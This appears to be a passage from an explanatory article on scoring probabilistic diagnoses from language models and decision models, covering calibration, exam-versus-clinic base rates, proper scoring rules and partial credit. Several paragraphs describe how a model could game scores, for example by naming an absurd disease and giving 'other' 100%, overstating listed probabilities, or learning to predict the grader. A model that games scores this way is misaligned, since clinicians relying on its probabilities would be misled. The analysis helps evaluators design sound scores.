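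When a model's output is partly random, the same question may produce different diagnoses. If seven of ten answers are "appendicitis", the evaluator can record a probability of 70%. The developer controls this randomness with a setting called *temperature*. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more alike, so the recorded probability can rise without any new information about the patient.

Estimating probabilities by counting a model's repeated answers adds sampling error. If the model would give three diseases in 70%, 20% and 10% of a very large number of attempts, estimating those shares from n attempts adds (1 − 0.54)/n to the expected quadratic score, where 0.54 is the sum of the squared shares. For ten attempts, this is 0.046. A disease that appears in 5% of answers will also be missing from all ten attempts about 60% of the time, and if the patient has that disease, the logarithmic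 score is then infinite.

Even a million attempts would measure only how consistent the model is. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, point out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They compared several methods on published case reports covering seven conditions, using six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The averages were:

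| Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | Quadratic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 46.4% | 0.848 |
| Numbers the model wrote | 51.9% | 0.615 |
| Answers to eight wordings of the question | 52.0% | 0.688 |
| Repeated answers to one wording | 76.7% | 0.413 |

Equal probabilities for seven conditions would score 0.857, so the word probabilities scored little better than that. Repeated answers did best, but mainly because more of them were right. If the evaluator had given each final answer 100%, the 23.3% that were wrong would have produced a score of 2 × 0.233 = 0.47, not much worse than the actual 0.413. Disagreement among the repeated answers also did poorly at identifying which cases the model got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.584, compared with 0.760 for the word probabilities.

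Sharma and colleagues propose using the model in a way closer to Bayes' theorem. The model writes descriptions of invented patients with each disease, and the program raises the probability of diseases whose descriptions resemble the real patient's. With one of the models, this method scored 0.068 on the same case reports, but a much simpler classifier that measured the similarity of the texts, calibrated on a fifth of the cases, scored 0.054. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from comparing texts. The main advantages of the new method are that it needs no calibration cases and lets a doctor supply each disease's starting probability.

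### Models trained to give probabilities

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a *decision model*. It reads a description and a list of up to 255 options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The company trained it to make these probabilities match observed frequencies. Within a month, more than 100 decision models appeared on public rankings, including some from OpenAI and Microsoft.

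This training improves calibration on some tasks but cannot supply missing medical knowledge. On Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's exam questions, Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol (calibration error 0.063 against 0.146), but GPT-6 Sol had the better quadratic score (0.316 against 0.343) because it answered more questions correctly. On 915 difficult published cases with four options each, the quadratic scores were 0.293 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.570 for Jev. Assigning equal probabilities to the four options would score 0.75.

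You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, compared Jev with four general models on *triage*, deciding what care a patient needs. The models chose among urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care and asking for more information, at 135 points in 62 reconstructed cases. The study measured their choices with the F1 score, averaged over the four actions. For the fixed-frequency baseline, the researchers took the share of each action in a separate set of cases and gave the same four probabilities every time. The results, in order of quadratic score, were:

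| | Choice of action, F1 (higher is better) | Quadratic score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.461 | 0.610 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.510 | 0.630 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.564 | 0.632 | 0.241 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.512 | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Fixed frequencies | 0.131 | 0.730 | 0.009 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.108 | 0.750 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.793 | 0.317 |

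(The calibration error for equal probabilities is calculated here from the published accuracy.)

Jev ranked fourth of the five models at choosing an action but had the best quadratic score. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose far better than either baseline, but its probabilities scored worse than assigning 25% to each action. With so few cases, some of these differences may be due to chance. The 95% interval for Jev's improvement over equal probabilities runs from 5% to 31%, and the interval for Gemini's difference includes zero. Jev's lead of 0.020 over DeepSeek Flash is too small to mean much.

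The fixed frequencies had by far the lowest calibration error among the published figures, although they are the same for every patient. They gave non-urgent care a probability of 36.5%, and it was the right action 35.6% of the time, so the error was 0.009. Selecting a system by calibration error alone would therefore favor this one, which would send every patient to non-urgent care.

On the logarithmic score, Jev (−1.371) did slightly worse than the fixed frequencies (−1.347), probably because it assigned almost no probability to the right action at a few points.

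Jev's answers also depended on how the researchers asked the question. It chose "ask for more information" at only 3 of the 37 points where that was right. When they asked separately whether the information was sufficient, it asked for more at 36 of those 37 points, but also at 54 of the 98 points where it had enough. Neither set of probabilities scored better than a fixed frequency on the two-outcome quadratic score (0.203 and 0.212, against 0.199; lower is better).

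### Exam answers and patients

Most tests of decision models use exam questions. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave 13 decision models 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical exam questions. Among answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 90%, Jev was wrong on 1.7% (15 of 877), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 2.7% and Solar Decide Flash on 12.8% (96 of 752). Jev's average probability for these answers was 98.2%, and 98.3% of them were right. Solar Decide, a model related to Solar Decide Flash, had an average of 97.9%, but only 89.2% of its answers were right. A hospital therefore can't use the same probability cut-off for all models.

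A model that is perfectly calibrated on exam questions could still give badly wrong probabilities for patients, so a cut-off that works on exams may not work in the clinic. The probability in an exam is the chance that the answer key contains a certain letter. Exam writers include one correct option, supply enough information to find it, and ask about rare diseases far more often than doctors see them. Suppose a set of findings is ten times as common in a rare disease as in a common one. If exams feature the two diseases equally often, the rare one is the right answer to 10/11, or 91%, of questions with those findings. In a clinic where the common disease is 100 times as frequent, the same findings give the rare disease a probability of 10/110, or 9%.

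Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested the same models on exam questions and on diagnostic cases, most of which came from published reports. Of the exam answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90%, 98.5% were correct. On 52 cases with the right diagnosis among the options, only 84.6% of such answers were correct. That is 11 of just 13 answers, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 96%. But Jev's overall accuracy also fell, from about 92% on the exam questions to 50% on the cases, where its average probability for the chosen diagnosis was 66%. GPT-6 Luna did better on the cases, with 21 of its 22 answers at or above 90% correct.

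Even these cases are easier than practice because the model only has to recognise the right diagnosis in a list. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier result in which OpenAI's o1 was right on 61.9% of a set of difficult cases when given four options and 31.1% without them. Freyer and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered 96.9% of the exam questions correctly, but they asked it only for the letter of its answer, so there were no probabilities to score.

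### Diagnoses in free text

When a model writes its own list of diagnoses, the evaluator has to decide what probability to assign to diseases the model does not mention. *DDX-TRACE* requires four diagnoses with probabilities that sum to 1, so every other disease gets a probability of 0. If the patient's disease is not among the four, the logarithmic score is infinite.

The quadratic score stays finite, but requiring the listed probabilities to total 100% makes it improper. Suppose the best available probabilities for four listed diseases are 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with the other 25% spread thinly over many diseases. The expected penalty grows with the squared distance from these values, so a model minimizes it by adding 6.25 percentage points to each of the four, which overstates the probability of every disease it lists.

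Dropping the requirement solves the problem. The evaluator treats each disease as a yes-or-no question, counts unnamed ones as 0%, and adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes. Under this rule, a model limited to four names gets the best (lowest) expected score by naming the four most probable diseases and giving each its honest probability. Leaving out a disease with a probability of 5% adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected score.

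The logarithmic score requires the list of candidate diagnoses to include an entry for "other". Ling's lists have 8 to 12 candidates plus this entry. The score is proper if the evaluator fixes the list beforehand. If the model can choose the list, it can name one absurd disease, give "other" 100% and get a perfect score. A model can write its own list only if a rule fixed in advance divides the "other" probability among the unlisted diseases, for example in proportion to their frequency among earlier patients. When the correct diagnosis is unlisted, the score is then the logarithm of that disease's share, so vague answers no longer score well.

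A model may not use an "other" option sensibly. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's exam included 100 questions about an organ that does not exist. Jev could answer "I don't know" or "none of the above" but chose one of the medical answers 52 times.

Synonyms can distort the score even when the list of diagnoses is complete. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" 30%, "myocardial infarction" 30% and acid reflux 40%, and the patient has had a heart attack. The first two are the same diagnosis, so the quadratic score should be 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, but a computer that matches only the exact words gives 0.74. Merging synonyms keeps the score proper as long as the evaluator decides which names are equivalent without looking at the results. "Pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" are harder because one includes the other. A patient can have both, so they need separate yes-or-no questions.

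### Partial credit

Graders often want to give partial credit for a nearly correct answer. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives each listed diagnosis 1 point if it is correct, half a point if it is partly correct and none if it is wrong. If the reference list has five diagnoses, only the model's best five count, and penalties begin after the tenth. A model can therefore add unlikely diseases up to the tenth without losing points, and the score does not depend on probabilities.

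*DDX-TRACE* does use the probabilities, in its confidence score. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labels each diagnosis as exact, acceptable or unmatched, and the score is the total probability of the exact and acceptable diagnoses minus that of the unmatched ones. Since the four probabilities sum to 1, this equals twice the probability on exact and acceptable diagnoses, minus 1. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models tested and had the best final score, 0.531, which means it put about 77% of its probability on diagnoses that it then labelled exact or acceptable as the grader. GPT-5.4 scored 0.183 (59%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.122 (56%).

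These percentages are a useful description, but the score rewards overconfidence, as does the average probability for the actual disease. Suppose four diagnoses have chances of 70%, 40%, 20% and 10% of being accepted. Assigning them probabilities of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% gives an expected score of 0.04, while assigning 100% to the first gives 0.40. The score also treats certainty about the actual disease the same as certainty about an acceptable alternative.

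An evaluator can give partial credit for near misses and keep the score proper by adding a second quadratic score for broader groups of diseases, fixed in advance, because the sum of two proper scores is also proper. Suppose a patient has a clot in the lung. One program gave the clot 30% and pneumonia 70%, and another gave the clot 30% and acid reflux 70%. Both score 0.98 on the individual diseases. On whether the patient has a lung disease, the first program scores 0 and the second scores 0.98, so the first program's total penalty is half the second's.

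Alternatively, the model can output the probability that the grader will accept each diagnosis, and the evaluator can score each one as a yes-or-no question. This method is also proper, but it rewards predicting the grader. If a grader accepts 95% of correct diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones, a disease with a true probability of 5% has a 14% chance of being accepted, and a model trained on this score would learn to output 14% instead of 5%.
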